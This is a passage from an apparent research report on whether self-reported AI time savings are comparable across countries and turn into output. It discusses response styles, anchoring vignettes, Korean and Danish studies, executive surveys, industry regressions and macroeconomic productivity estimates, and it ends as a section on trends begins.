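In *Measurement invariance of the artificial intelligence attitude scale*, Talik, Talik and Grassini (2025) tested four statements about AI with 511 people in Poland, 230 in the UK and 300 in the US. People rated from 1 to 10 how much they agreed that AI would improve their life, that it would improve their work, that they would use it in future, and that it is positive for humanity.

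The structure was the same in all three countries. The loadings matched for the three statements about people's own lives, but not for the one about humanity. The intercepts did not match. Forcing them to be equal lowered the equation's fit to the data by 0.025 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit, and a drop of more than 0.010 usually counts as a failure. Talik and colleagues advise against comparing general attitudes between the three countries.

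Whether Poles or the British look more positive about AI depends on the statement they rate. Poles had the higher average on whether AI would improve their life (5.35, against 5.06 for the British), but the British had the higher average on whether it would improve their work (5.09, against 4.98 for Poles). Some of this difference could come from the date or the panel instead of the country, because the British and American answers came from an earlier study, and the Poles answered later and through a different survey company.

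Oksanen, Osma and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping AI learning readiness self-efficacy worldwide*, got a better result with a scale of people's confidence that they can learn to use AI. They collected 20,173 responses in 17 samples, including several from Finland, and used 13,796 of those responses to compare 12 countries. The scale's structure and loadings matched across countries. Requiring equal intercepts as well reduced the fit by 0.009, just inside the limit of 0.010.

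Oksanen and colleagues conclude that the scale works equally well across these countries. But all five statements begin "I'm confident in my ability", so people who agree with everything get high scores, and the test would not detect them. The results also closely resemble known response styles. On a scale from 5 to 35, Japan had the lowest average (19.3), while Brazil (28.7) and South Africa (28.1) had the highest. Japan's average is about 3.9 per question, almost exactly the middle of the seven-point scale.

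Response style is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If Brazilians were truly no more confident than the Japanese, the average Brazilian would have to be answering every question almost two points too high. The samples may explain another part, since Oksanen and colleagues acknowledge that their Brazilian and South African respondents were better educated and had better access to technology than their countries' populations.

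*A multinational assessment of AI literacy among university students* (Hornberger, Bewersdorff and colleagues, 2025) compared students' ratings of their own understanding of AI with their results on a test. In December 2023, 1,465 students in Germany, the UK and the US answered 30 questions on how AI works. They also rated themselves, for example by saying how far they agreed that they knew the basic principles of AI.

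German students scored highest on the test, by more than half a standard deviation, but rated their own AI abilities lowest. Hornberger and colleagues controlled for age, gender, degree and subject, so the larger share of engineering students in the German sample shouldn't explain this.

A general reluctance to agree can't be the whole reason either, because the German students agreed more than the others with positive statements about AI. The reference-group effect fits better. Of the German students, 26.5% had taken a course on AI, compared with 15.8% in the UK and 14.0% in the US, so a German student probably knows more people who understand the subject well. Modesty about their own abilities could also explain the difference, or people who learn more about AI may discover how much they don't know.

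Even the knowledge test had two questions that worked differently across countries. One was easier for German students than for equally knowledgeable British and American students, and the other was harder for them. Hornberger and colleagues removed both before comparing the countries.

The students rated their knowledge, not their time savings, and no one seems to have run a similar comparison for productivity. Still, the study's comparison with an accurate test shows that self-ratings can put countries in the wrong order.

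### Why are people in emerging economies keener on AI?

In the winter of 2024–25, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 adults in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. People in many emerging economies used AI more and viewed it more favourably than people in advanced economies. The same pattern could easily appear in productivity surveys.

Response style may explain some of the differences between countries, because people in poorer countries and in countries that put the group first tend to agree more with survey statements. *Who lets AI take over?* by Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026) used a 2023 survey that asked internet users in 35 countries whether they would accept AI as a doctor, a teacher for their child, a companion or a mental health adviser. Acceptance differed by nearly 30 percentage points between countries, even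 after adjustments for factors such as optimism, anxiety and trust in online information. Agreeing with any of the four statements meant accepting AI, so a habit of agreeing would look like acceptance. But if 40% of people in each of two countries truly accepted AI, the share who agree with anything would have to be 50 points higher in one country to create a 30-point gap. Response style could be adding to a real difference, but it's unlikely to have produced the whole gap.

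Gallup's 2026 results for 37 countries also provide some evidence against answering style as the explanation. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings outweighed negative ones in 34 of them. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports high levels of worry in Western countries. If emerging economies looked positive only because people there tend to agree with everything, they should also report a lot of worry.

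Another possibility is that people in emerging economies really do benefit more. They report using AI a lot. In a 2025 ADP survey, 41% of employees in India used AI nearly every day, followed by 39% in Nigeria and 36% in Vietnam, compared with one in five worldwide, the Free Press Journal reports. AI may be more useful to people who can't easily get expert advice elsewhere. But heavier use doesn't always come with more enthusiasm. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future.

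People who answer online surveys may also differ from other adults in their country. Suppose 50% of adults in a country are online, and 70% of them like AI, compared with 40% of those who are offline. An online survey would give 70%, when the true figure is 55%. In a country where 95% of adults are online and opinions split in the same way, the survey would still give 70%, but the true figure would be 68.5%. Gillespie and colleagues also collected their answers online. This problem may be smaller for surveys of AI's effects at work, since most people who use AI for their job are online.

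Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, favour a political explanation. They compared the results from the 47 countries with a 0-to-10 democracy index and found that people in less democratic countries accepted and trusted AI more. The index accounted for 35% to 40% of the gap between emerging and advanced economies. They suggest that people used to unexplained decisions may mind less when an AI system doesn't explain its decisions, and that respect for authority could make people accept decisions from above.

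Respect for authority could also make people agree with survey statements, so the political explanation is hard to separate from response style. Kiss and Rosa-García found that the link with democracy still held for acceptance after they controlled for how much each country puts the group first. This is some evidence against response style, because that cultural trait predicts agreeing. But the gap between emerging and advanced economies shrank or disappeared once they also controlled for age, education, income and AI literacy. Their literacy measure includes how well people say they can use AI. Someone who agrees with everything will claim both to trust AI and to be good at using it, so part of what looks like literacy could be response style.

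These data can't show how much each explanation contributes, because they cover only 47 countries and the explanations tend to be true of the same ones. The worry in Western countries suggests that at least part of the difference in feelings is real, but it doesn't establish that workers in emerging economies save more time.

### A vignette about time saved

Researchers can measure how people use a scale by asking everyone to rate the same fictional people. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) proposed these short descriptions, called anchoring vignettes, to make surveys more comparable between cultures. Here is how a survey about AI might use them:

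- Ana uses AI to tidy up her emails. She finishes her week's work half an hour sooner than she would without it.
- Ben uses AI to draft a weekly report. He finishes two hours sooner.
- Chloe uses AI for most of her writing and research. She finishes six hours sooner.

Respondents rate how much time AI saves Ana, Ben and Chloe, and then how much it saves them, from 1 ("hardly any") to 5 ("a great deal"). Suppose a typical worker in each of two countries answers as follows:

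| | Worker in country A | Worker in country B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (half an hour) | 3 | 1 |
| Ben (two hours) | 5 | 2 |
| Chloe (six hours) | 5 | 4 |
| Own saving | 4 | 3 |

On the raw ratings, A is ahead by 4 to 3. But the worker in A places herself between Ana and Ben, so she believes she saves between half an hour and two hours. The worker in B places himself between Ben and Chloe, so he believes he saves between two and six hours, which puts B ahead in the corrected ranking. Researchers would repeat this for every respondent and compare how many in each country fall below Ana, between Ana and Ben, and so on.

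The correction depends on two assumptions. One is response consistency, meaning that people use the scale in the same way for themselves as for Ana, Ben and Chloe. A worker who wants to impress her employer might exaggerate her own saving but not Ana's, and the correction would then leave her exaggeration in place.

The other assumption, vignette equivalence, is that people in every country understand each description the same way. If a weekly report is a two-page form in one country and a forty-page document in another, respondents will picture Ben doing different amounts of work. Stating the hours saved helps, but it makes the vignettes so exact that researchers might do better to ask people directly about their own hours.

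Vignettes also can't correct for people who misjudge how much time they saved. Someone who wrongly believes she saved three hours will still rate herself between Ben and Chloe. The method would be most useful for surveys that use vague ratings and can't switch to hours, for example because they need to stay comparable with earlier years.

### Gallup's questions for 140 countries

Survey designers can fix other problems before the survey starts. For its 2026 World Poll, Gallup worked with Microsoft to write questions about AI for more than 140 countries. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho) describes how local interviewers tested drafts with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the UK in late 2025, asking them what they thought each question meant and how they arrived at an answer.

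Most participants took AI to mean chatbots. Some South Africans called any AI tool "ChatGPT". Defining AI abstractly, as technology that does things that usually need human thinking, confused people more than it helped. Gallup's final version instead lists common uses, such as writing text and creating images, and names tools that are well known in each country so that the meaning can stay the same across countries.

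Gallup also dropped a question that asked whether AI made people feel more hopeful or more worried. Participants disliked having to choose, and one Indian participant described herself as 70% hopeful and 30% worried. The final version asks separately, yes or no, whether AI makes people feel happy, sad, worried and so on. This lets people express mixed feelings and lets researchers see whether people in a country say yes to everything.

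Gallup split its "daily" category of AI use because it covered everyone from people who opened AI once a day to people who used it constantly, and these two groups felt very differently about AI. If two countries have the same number of daily users, the one with more constant users could save far more time.

Gallup doesn't ask people who say they have never heard of AI whether they use it, which could make AI use look less common than it is. A similar question order lowered reported use when Bick and colleagues tested it in the US. The undercount could be larger in countries where more people use AI without knowing the term, though Gallup defines AI by its everyday uses, which should help.

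With 48 participants, Gallup could find confusing questions, but it couldn't measure response styles or test whether intercepts match across countries. Lau and Nugroho say Gallup will check whether its definition produces comparable answers as the data come in.

### Which productivity questions are most exposed?

Questions about AI and productivity range from vague statements to exact counts, and response style affects the vague ones more.

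| Type of question | Example | What response style can do | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | "AI makes me more productive" | People who agree with everything raise the score | High |
| Rating without units | Time saved, from "hardly any" to "a great deal" | Extreme and middle styles shift answers, and people compare themselves with colleagues | High |
| More, less or the same | Does searching take less time than before? | People with a middle style choose "the same" | Medium |
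| Hours | How many more hours would last week's work have taken? | People with a middle style choose a middle band | Lower |
| Yes or no | Did you use AI for work last week? | People who agree with everything count as users | Lower |

Asking about hours saved is safer because an hour is the same length in every country, and workers can count their own hours without knowing what their colleagues save. Heine and colleagues recommend more objective scales for this reason. But response style can still affect which band of hours a worker picks. Suppose AI users in a country save 1.5 hours a week on average, but a quarter of them ignore the question and pick an answer near the middle of the list, worth about 2.5 hours. The survey's average would then be 1.75 hours, or 17% too high.

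People's answering habits seem to affect factual questions too. In *Response styles in factual items*, He and van de Vijver (2016) analysed answers from 152,514 people in 22 countries to yes-or-no questions and to questions such as how often they read a newspaper, from "never" to "every day". Some people were more likely to choose the ends of the scale, whatever the question was about. In countries where people chose extreme answers to factual questions, they also tended to do so on opinion questions, with a correlation of 0.51. For the tendency to agree, the correlation was only 0.32, which could be chance with 21 countries. Some of this pattern may also reflect real behaviour, since a person who reads, writes and calculates every day at work will honestly tick "every day" for all three.

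This suggests that researchers can learn little about yes-or-no answers on AI use from people's habit of agreeing on opinion questions. The main gaps in the seven-country survey are also too wide for differences in answering style to explain alone. For style alone to produce the 16-point gap in AI use between the US and France, a fifth of Americans would have to say yes to any question while no French workers did. Style could still change the order of countries that are only a few points apart.

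Smith and colleagues list four ways researchers have dealt with response styles: including reversed statements, adjusting each person's answers for how that person answers in general, using something other than an agreement scale, and statistically estimating and removing the tendency to agree. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas (2013) observe in *Response Styles in Survey Research* that few studies control for response styles.

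ADP has had its own correction since 2021. In outline, it removes people who gave the same answer to every question, measures how much people in each country agree and disagree, and uses their answers on other subjects to adjust the answers under study. Suppose workers in one country average 4.3 out of 5 on a range of unrelated statements, compared with 3.9 across all countries. A simple version of the correction would subtract 0.4 from their answers about AI, turning a score of 4.4 into 4.0. If people in that country really are more satisfied with most things, this would remove a true difference. Chumney and Hayes accept that every such method makes assumptions and that none suits all data.

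The same institute now asks about AI in its yearly survey of more than 39,000 workers in 36 markets. Hayes and Northup, in *AI powers into the workplace*, report that half of these workers use AI at least several times a week, and that users reported higher engagement and less stress. It is unclear whether ADP corrected the AI results for response style, although Hayes helped write the 2021 method, which was designed for answers like those on engagement.

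None of the surveys of time savings or productivity in earlier sections appears to have made such a correction. Borrowing one from another survey would be risky, because response styles depend on the type of question. Smith and colleagues compared an agreement scale with one that asked people how similar they were to a person described briefly. People agreed most in cultures that value harmony on the first scale, but in cultures that value self-reliance on the second. A correction based on ADP's engagement questions could therefore make answers about hours less accurate.

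For questions about productivity, the easiest check is a reversed statement. A survey could randomly give half of its respondents in each country "AI makes me more productive" and the other half "AI does not make me more productive", which would add no time to the survey. If the shares agreeing with the two statements added up to 105% in one country and 125% in another, researchers would know how far to distrust the gap between the two countries' reported gains.

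## Do reported time savings turn into output?

Like the analyst in the introduction, workers who report their time savings accurately may still not be producing more. Suppose AI saves a worker two hours in a 40-hour week. She spends half an hour on longer breaks, half an hour checking reports that colleagues wrote with AI, and an hour tidying a spreadsheet, which is worth half as much to her employer as her usual work. She truthfully reports saving 5% of her week, but her employer gains the equivalent of half an hour of her usual work, or 1.25% of her week.

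Even when workers report their time savings accurately, output can rise by less if a later step in the work can't keep up. Suppose a firm's junior lawyers can draft five contracts a week and the partner who checks them can review six, so the firm completes five. If AI halves the drafting time, the juniors can draft ten, but the firm completes only six. If the AI drafts contain more mistakes and the partner can review only five a week, the firm completes five, as before.

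### Time and output in South Korea

Unlike most surveys of time savings, the Korean survey in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, published in February 2026, also asked about output. For each of a worker's main tasks, Suh and Oh asked how much time AI had saved and what the worker's output was now if it had been 100 before AI. The correlation between time saved and the change in output was 0.008, practically zero, and it stayed near zero after adjusting for age, education, occupation and industry.

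Suh and Oh conclude that time savings overstate the gain in output. However, their question about time counts only the hours that people no longer spend on a task. Imagine three workers who each used to spend ten hours a week on a task that AI lets them do in eight:

| What the worker does | Hours now spent on the task | Time saving reported | Output reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces the same amount | 8 | 20% | 100 |
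| Produces a bit more | 9 | 10% | 112.5 |
| Works as long as before | 10 | 0% | 125 |

AI makes all three workers in this example 25% more productive per hour, but those who report saving more time report less extra output. In a real survey, AI also helps some workers more than others, which would tend to make time savings and output rise together, and the two effects could cancel out. Workers also guess both numbers, and random errors in their guesses would weaken any correlation. A correlation near zero is good evidence that economists can't work out a Korean worker's extra output from the time she reports saving, but weak evidence that output didn't rise. The average change in output would be better evidence of whether it rose.

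The answers about output are also odd, since 36.1% of users said their output had fallen. Of these, 40.4% said it was because they weren't used to AI yet. Some may really be producing less while they learn, but others may have misread the scale and entered 20 when they meant 20% more.

Suh and Oh also asked people how long they were at work and how much of that time they actually worked. They estimate that AI raised the share of time at work that users spend on leisure by 1.3 percentage points, and they argue that workers take their gains mainly as leisure. But users reported saving 3.8% of their working time, which would have raised that share by about three points if they had spent it all on leisure. Leisure therefore seems to explain less than half of the saving.

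Workers benefit from saving time even if productivity statistics don't change. Among people with the same change in output, reported job satisfaction improved by about 0.4 points more, on a scale from −5 to 5, for every additional 10% of time saved.

People seem to use saved time similarly at home. *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a Stanford-led study of browsing data from 200,000 US households. The study found that generative AI made online chores such as planning a trip 76% to 176% more efficient, and that people spent the extra time with friends or watching television. At work, though, a manager may notice the spare time and assign more work.

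### Danish pay records

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) links Danish workers' survey answers to official monthly records of each person's pay and hours, so only one side of the comparison relies on workers' own reports. Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 workers to take the survey in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and about 25,000 responded each time. They worked in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, including accounting, teaching and software development.

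AI users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their work hours. They reported saving about 25 minutes on days they used a chatbot, but they used one only every third or fourth day. Reported savings ranged from 0.6% for teachers whose schools didn't encourage AI to 6.8% for marketing professionals whose employers did.

Users earned about 7% more than similar non-users, which could look like a reward for higher productivity. To check, Humlum and Vestergaard calculated

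effect of AI = (users' pay after − users' pay before) − (non-users' pay after − non-users' pay before)

where "before" and "after" refer to the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Subtracting the change for non-users removes inflation and anything else that affected both groups. The effect was close to zero, because users had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. The same method found no effect on hours. By June 2024, the data ruled out an average effect on either of more than 1%.

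In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) extended the records to December 2024. Average effects on pay and hours were still close to zero, and this time they could rule out effects above 2%. They found no gain in pay even for people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day. Total hours worked also changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged AI than at others.

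The only change in the records was that users moved to new occupations more often. The pay of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' pay, but too few moved to raise the average. People often change occupation for better pay anyway, so AI may not have caused much of the faster growth.

These results don't rule out that the time savings raised output, because pay is a poor measure of output. When a firm becomes more productive, it usually passes only a small part of the gain on to its staff. Humlum and Vestergaard cite estimates of 5% to 15% by Card and colleagues (2018). Even if the whole 2.8% saving had become output, users' pay would have risen by at most 2.8% × 0.15 = 0.4%, which is too small for either version of the study to detect. Even saving an hour a day, an eighth of a working day, would add just under 2% to pay. The records do rule out that workers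 received the full value of their savings, but few economists would have expected that.

Recorded hours have a similar problem, since employers' records don't change when someone works less hard at her desk. Company revenue would be a better test, but Humlum and Vestergaard had revenue data only up to 2022.

In the 2026 version of the Danish study, 85% of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, while fewer than 10% mentioned more breaks or leisure. This is hard to reconcile with the Korean conclusion. Danish workers may really rest less, but they were also asked directly, and few people like to tell a government agency that they spend saved time on breaks. Suh and Oh asked about time actually worked, which makes extra breaks easier to admit.

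Some of the other tasks exist only because of AI. Of the new AI-related tasks workers described, 35% involved checking the quality of AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Many teachers, for example, now look for homework that students wrote with AI. About 4% of people who had never used a chatbot also reported new work because of AI. Surveys that count non-users as saving nothing leave out this lost time, but it is probably small. If each of these people lost an hour a week, the loss would be about 0.1% of all non-users' hours.

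### What executives report

Executives are better placed than workers to see whether a firm sells more per employee. In the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% of executives had seen no effect of AI on their firm's productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% had seen none on employment.

These answers don't rule out small gains, because an executive who answers "no effect" may not have noticed one. Even the entire 2.3% time saving that Bick and colleagues estimated for the US would have raised sales per employee by less than 0.8% a year, and a change in prices or one lost customer could easily hide that. Also, only 69% of the firms used AI at all, so the 11% that noticed an effect on productivity could be up to 16% of the firms that used it.

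The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years (2.25% in the US), with output rising by 0.8% and employment falling by 0.7%. Nearly half of the expected productivity gain would therefore come from employing fewer people. Yotzov and colleagues also surveyed US employees, who expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%. At least one group will be wrong, and neither has much experience to base a forecast on.

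Baslandze and colleagues surveyed US finance chiefs in the winter of 2025–26, in a study by the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond and Duke University. The finance chiefs' direct answers about output per worker were higher than the gains implied by their answers about revenue and employment, both for 2025 and in their forecasts for 2026:

| | Gain reported directly | Gain implied by revenue and employment |
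|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 2026 (expected) | 3.0% | 1.8% |

The gain reported for 2025 is the same as the gain implied for 2026, and the two are close in each of the four sectors studied. This fits the view of Baslandze and colleagues that revenue lags behind output, and suggests a delay of about a year. For instance, a firm might use AI to improve a product but not raise its price until the next contract.

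However, the 2026 figures are forecasts, so overly optimistic finance chiefs would produce the same pattern. John Graham, one of the economists who ran the survey, told Fortune (2026) that optimism was a possible explanation, but he thought timing was the main one. Some of the time workers save may also never reach customers, for the reasons given at the start of this section. The survey data aren't enough to separate these explanations.

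The implied gain also relies on self-reports, since finance chiefs have to guess how much of their revenue is due to AI. They also answered in broad ranges. If AI raised a firm's output per worker by 1.1% and its revenue by 0.9%, its finance chief might tick "1 to 5%" for output and "little to no change" for revenue, which Baslandze and colleagues would count as 3% and 0%. They repeated the calculation using the ends of each range instead of the middle, and the gap remained, so rounding probably doesn't fully explain it.

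The two surveys of executives measured productivity differently and got different results. Yotzov and colleagues defined it as sales per employee, and nine in ten executives saw no effect. Baslandze and colleagues asked about output per worker, and the average finance chief reported a gain of 1.8%. When Baslandze and colleagues calculated the gain from revenue instead, at least three quarters of firms had no gain in 2025, and at least one in ten had a gain of 3% or more. The latter share is close to the 11% of executives in the other survey who noticed an effect. Executives seem to see AI's effects in their employees' work more often than in their sales, as workers' reports would lead one to expect.

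Economists have seen this with computers. Rogelberg writes that US productivity growth fell from 2.9% a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.1% afterwards, while computers were spreading. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Growth picked up from 1995, after firms had time to reorganise their work around computers over several years. In *AI, productivity, and work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues think AI could follow the same path. A delay between adopting AI and seeing higher productivity is therefore plausible, but a technology that never raised productivity much would look the same in its early years.

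### Do industries that use more AI grow faster?

National statistics don't depend on anyone's opinion of AI. Bick and colleagues compared industries in 29 European countries to see whether those that use more AI have become more productive. They estimated

yearly productivity growth = β × share of firms using AI + country effect + industry effect + error

The country effect removes whatever speeds up or slows down all industries in a country, such as a recession. The industry effect does the same for whatever affects one industry in all countries. This leaves a comparison of, say, Danish construction with what one would expect from Denmark and from construction in general.

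If β is 0.10, an industry where the share of firms using AI is ten percentage points higher grows 1 percentage point faster each year (0.10 × 10), or 5 points over five years. Bick and colleagues estimated β in four ways for each period, with and without extreme values and the volatile utilities industry.

| Period | Main estimate of β | Other estimates | Extra growth over the period for 10 points more AI use |
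|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | 0.025 (p = 0.48) | 0.010 to 0.022 | Not distinguishable from zero |
| 2019–2024 | 0.100 (p = 0.025) | 0.048 to 0.074 | 2.4 to 5.0 points |
| 2022–2024 | 0.259 (p = 0.014) | 0.108 to 0.146 | 2.2 to 5.2 points |

In the US, productivity growth rose further above its pre-pandemic trend in industries where a larger share of workers use AI. A share ten percentage points higher went with 3.7 points of extra growth between 2019 and 2025, and 2.9 points between 2022 and 2025. Two different methods on two continents gave similar results, so the link is less likely to be pure chance.

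The row for 2015 to 2019 is a placebo test, since AI adoption in 2025 should have no effect on growth before generative AI existed. If the industries that now use AI had already been growing faster then, the later link would probably reflect some long-standing advantage. Bick and colleagues found no significant link in those years, which makes that explanation less likely.

But the test isn't very precise. Working back from the p-value, the 95% confidence interval for the placebo estimate runs from about −0.05 to 0.10. That range includes three of the four estimates for 2019 to 2024, and the fourth is just outside it. It therefore remains possible that the industries that now use AI already had almost the same advantage before the pandemic. Bick and colleagues ran the same test on employment, and in the main version, industries that now use more AI had significantly faster job growth between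 2015 and 2019. The result disappeared when they dropped extreme values or utilities, but it still raises the possibility that these industries differed from others all along.

A placebo test also can't detect anything that changed after 2019. The pandemic pushed some industries into remote work and new software, and the firms that invested most in these may also have been quick to adopt AI. Productivity may lead to AI use rather than the other way round, since successful firms have more money and skilled staff to try new tools. Humlum and Vestergaard found that more productive Danish firms were more likely to encourage chatbot use, and Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms were more likely to use AI.

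The estimates also look too large to be the effect of AI alone. In the US, an extra ten points of workers using AI went with 2.9 to 3.7 points of extra productivity. If AI caused all of this and only its users became more productive, each additional user would have to produce 29% to 37% more. US users report saving 6.1% of their hours. Even if they turned every saved hour into output, ten points more users would add only about 0.6 points of productivity, about a fifth or a sixth of the estimates. AI may also raise productivity in ways that users don't count as saved time, such as by improving quality, but these benefits would have to be several times larger than the time savings to explain the whole link. Much of the link therefore probably comes from something other than AI.

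## How far would errors in self-reports move economic forecasts?

Economists can't yet use industry statistics to separate AI's contribution to productivity from everything else, so those who want a figure for the whole economy often start from workers' reports. In a widely cited estimate from February 2025, St. Louis Fed economists calculated that generative AI had raised US productivity by 1.1%. They multiplied several numbers together to get this figure, so a 10% error in any one of them changes the result by 10%.

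### From answers to a national figure

In simplified form, the calculation is

productivity gain = share of workers who use AI × saving per user × wage adjustment × labour share

The first two terms give the aggregate time saving, which was 1.4% of US work hours in November 2024.

The wage adjustment reflects an assumption that an hour of highly paid work produces more. Suppose two workers work the same hours. One earns $60 an hour and saves 4% of her time, while the other earns $20 and saves nothing. Together they save 2% of their hours, but 3% of the value of those hours. In the St. Louis Fed's data, computing and maths workers saved 2.5% of their time and personal service workers 0.4%, so weighting by wages should raise the total.

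The labour share comes from a production function, a formula for how much an economy produces with given amounts of labour and capital (machines, buildings and software). A common one is

output = efficiency × capital^(1 − λ) × labour^λ

where λ, the labour share, is the part of national income that goes to workers, often put at about two thirds. If AI lets people do 1% more work with the same capital, output rises by only λ%, because the extra work has to make do with the same equipment. As an illustration, a wage-adjusted saving of 1.65% and a labour share of two thirds would give the St. Louis Fed's 1.1%.

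In *Mind the Gap*, Bick and colleagues subtract European time savings from American time savings without adjusting for wages or the labour share. They put the resulting US lead in labour productivity at 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points. Scaling the savings down as the St. Louis Fed did, from 1.4 to 1.1, would reduce the lead to 0.4 to 1.0 points. Their simpler method is easier to defend over a longer period, since firms tend to buy more equipment when work becomes more productive.

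The St. Louis Fed also estimated that workers are 33% more productive in each hour they use AI, and noted that this matches the average of several experiments. But respondents reported their daily use in broad ranges, so the Fed's economists could only estimate that people used AI in 1.3% to 5.4% of all work hours. The 33% comes from dividing 1.1% by the midpoint, 3.35%. Dividing by the ends of the range instead gives 85% or 20%, so the match with experiments is weaker than it looks.

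These figures describe late 2024. By the second quarter of 2026, the aggregate time saving had reached 2.2%. If the ratio of productivity gain to time saving was still 1.1 to 1.4, the productivity gain would be about 1.7%. Fortune (2026) was still quoting the 1.1% figure in July.

Forecasters also have to decide how much time each additional hour of AI use will save. Computing and maths workers used AI in nearly 12% of their hours and saved about 0.2 hours per hour of use, while personal service workers used it in 1.3% of their hours and saved about 0.3 hours per hour of use. Across occupations, an increase of ten percentage points in the share of work time spent using AI was associated with 1.7 more points of time saved. A forecaster who applied the personal service workers' rate to those ten points would predict 3.1 more points.

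### Forecasts built on experiments

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, avoided workers' reports altogether in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He started from lists of the tasks that make up each job and estimated that AI could affect about 20% of them, weighted by their economic value. He expected firms to find AI worth using on 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. For the gain on each task, he averaged the results of Noy and Zhang's writing experiment and Brynjolfsson and colleagues' customer support study, and got a 27% saving in labour costs. Since labour makes up only a bit more than half of the cost of such tasks, the total cost falls by about 14.4%. The gain for the whole economy is then

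4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

or roughly 0.7% over ten years.

The St. Louis Fed's estimate of the productivity gain from AI in the first two years after ChatGPT's launch was higher than Acemoglu's forecast for ten years. If the updated estimate of 1.7% is right, the gain by the middle of 2026 was more than twice his forecast. Either workers overstate their time savings a lot, or Acemoglu's inputs were too low.

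His estimate of how fast AI would spread now looks too low. Americans spent 5.2% of their work hours using AI in early 2026, already above the 4.6% of tasks he expected after a decade, although a share of hours isn't quite the same as a share of tasks. How much AI saves on each task is harder to settle. The next table holds the share of work hours at 5.2% and varies only the gain per hour of use.

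| Extra output per hour of AI use | Where the number comes from | Gain across all US work |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Average of three workplace experiments | 0.8% |
| 27% | Median of the eight experiments, in matching units | 1.4% |
| 44% | US workers' own reports | 2.3% |

Estimates based on workers' reports and on workplace experiments therefore differ by a factor of three, even when they assume the same amount of AI use. The 0.8% is probably too low for 2026, since those experiments tested older tools. But a forecaster who takes AI use from surveys and productivity gains from experiments at least avoids asking workers to imagine a week without AI, which they seem to find the hardest part of the survey.

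It is less clear how much official forecasts rely on these surveys. The web page for Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) lists uses of their work by the Congressional Budget Office, which makes economic projections for the US Congress, by the International Energy Agency, and in a speech by the Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook. This shows that officials know of the survey, but not that they put its time savings into their models.

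Official data have given little support to the larger estimates so far. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) points to total factor productivity, the output growth that more labour and capital can't explain. Adjusted for how hard firms were using their workers and machines, it grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. In about the last nine months of that period, the aggregate time saving in the quarterly US survey rose by 0.4 points, which would mean roughly 0.3% more output on the St. Louis Fed's ratio. That is about four times the official growth for the whole year. Other things may have lowered productivity, and one year of a volatile series can't refute the survey, but the two are hard to reconcile if every hour reported as saved became output.

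### Three errors in the seven-country figures

The table uses the seven-country survey to show how different reporting errors would change the estimated gains in output per hour, assuming that a saved hour is worth an average hour of work.

| | US | UK | European average | France | US lead over European average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports are accurate and all saved time becomes output | 2.3% | 1.8% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.9 points |
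| Everyone overstates twofold | 1.15% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.45 points |
| Only US users overstate, and truly save 4.8% instead of 6.1% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.4 points |
| Everyone overstates twofold, and half of the true saving becomes output | 0.58% | 0.45% | 0.35% | 0.25% | 0.23 points |

If all workers report twice the time they actually save, the US lead halves but the ranking of countries doesn't change. The numbers would be the same if the reports were accurate but only half of the saved hours became output. A forecaster with only the survey can't tell which is happening. The difference matters to firms, which can make better use of saved hours only if workers really saved them.

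Comparisons between countries suffer most if only Americans overstate their gains, because a small error could then change the ranking. US users would have to exaggerate by about 27% more than British users for the two countries to be level. Pressure at work could easily produce that difference, and American employers do encourage AI use more. To erase the US lead, Americans would have to exaggerate by about 64% more than the European average and 130% more than the French. It is therefore reasonable to believe that the US is ahead of France but to doubt that it is ahead of the UK.

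Differences in what workers do with saved time could also change how countries rank. If 40% of saved hours became output in the US and 60% in the UK, the gains would be 0.9% and 1.1%, and the UK would lead even if every worker had answered accurately. The Korean and Danish studies differ on how much saved time goes into leisure, so there is little basis for assigning each country its own share of saved hours that becomes output.

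Growth forecasts depend more on the size of the gain than on how countries rank. If AI added 2.3% between the launch of ChatGPT and early 2026, it contributed about 0.7 points a year, a third of normal US productivity growth. If everyone reports twice their true saving, it contributed 0.35 points a year, or 0.18 if only half of the true saving also becomes output. In an economy producing $30 trillion a year, roughly the size of the US, a 2.3% gain is worth $690 billion a year, and the 0.58% left after both adjustments is worth about $170 billion.

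Some inputs to the calculation could be much further off than others. US surveys that ask about the past week put adoption between 37% and 39%, so an error in the adoption rate would hardly change the result. The saving per user could lower the US figure to 0.8% if the workplace experiments are right, or raise it to 3.8% if people in the survey's top band really save 12 hours a week. Cutting the 0.8% again for saved time that never becomes output would be a mistake, because those experiments already measured output.

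### Level, ranking and trend

Some errors in self-reports make a forecast of the level of time savings useless without hiding the trend. According to The FRED Blog, aggregate time savings in the US rose from 1.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The table shows what the true figures would be under different errors.

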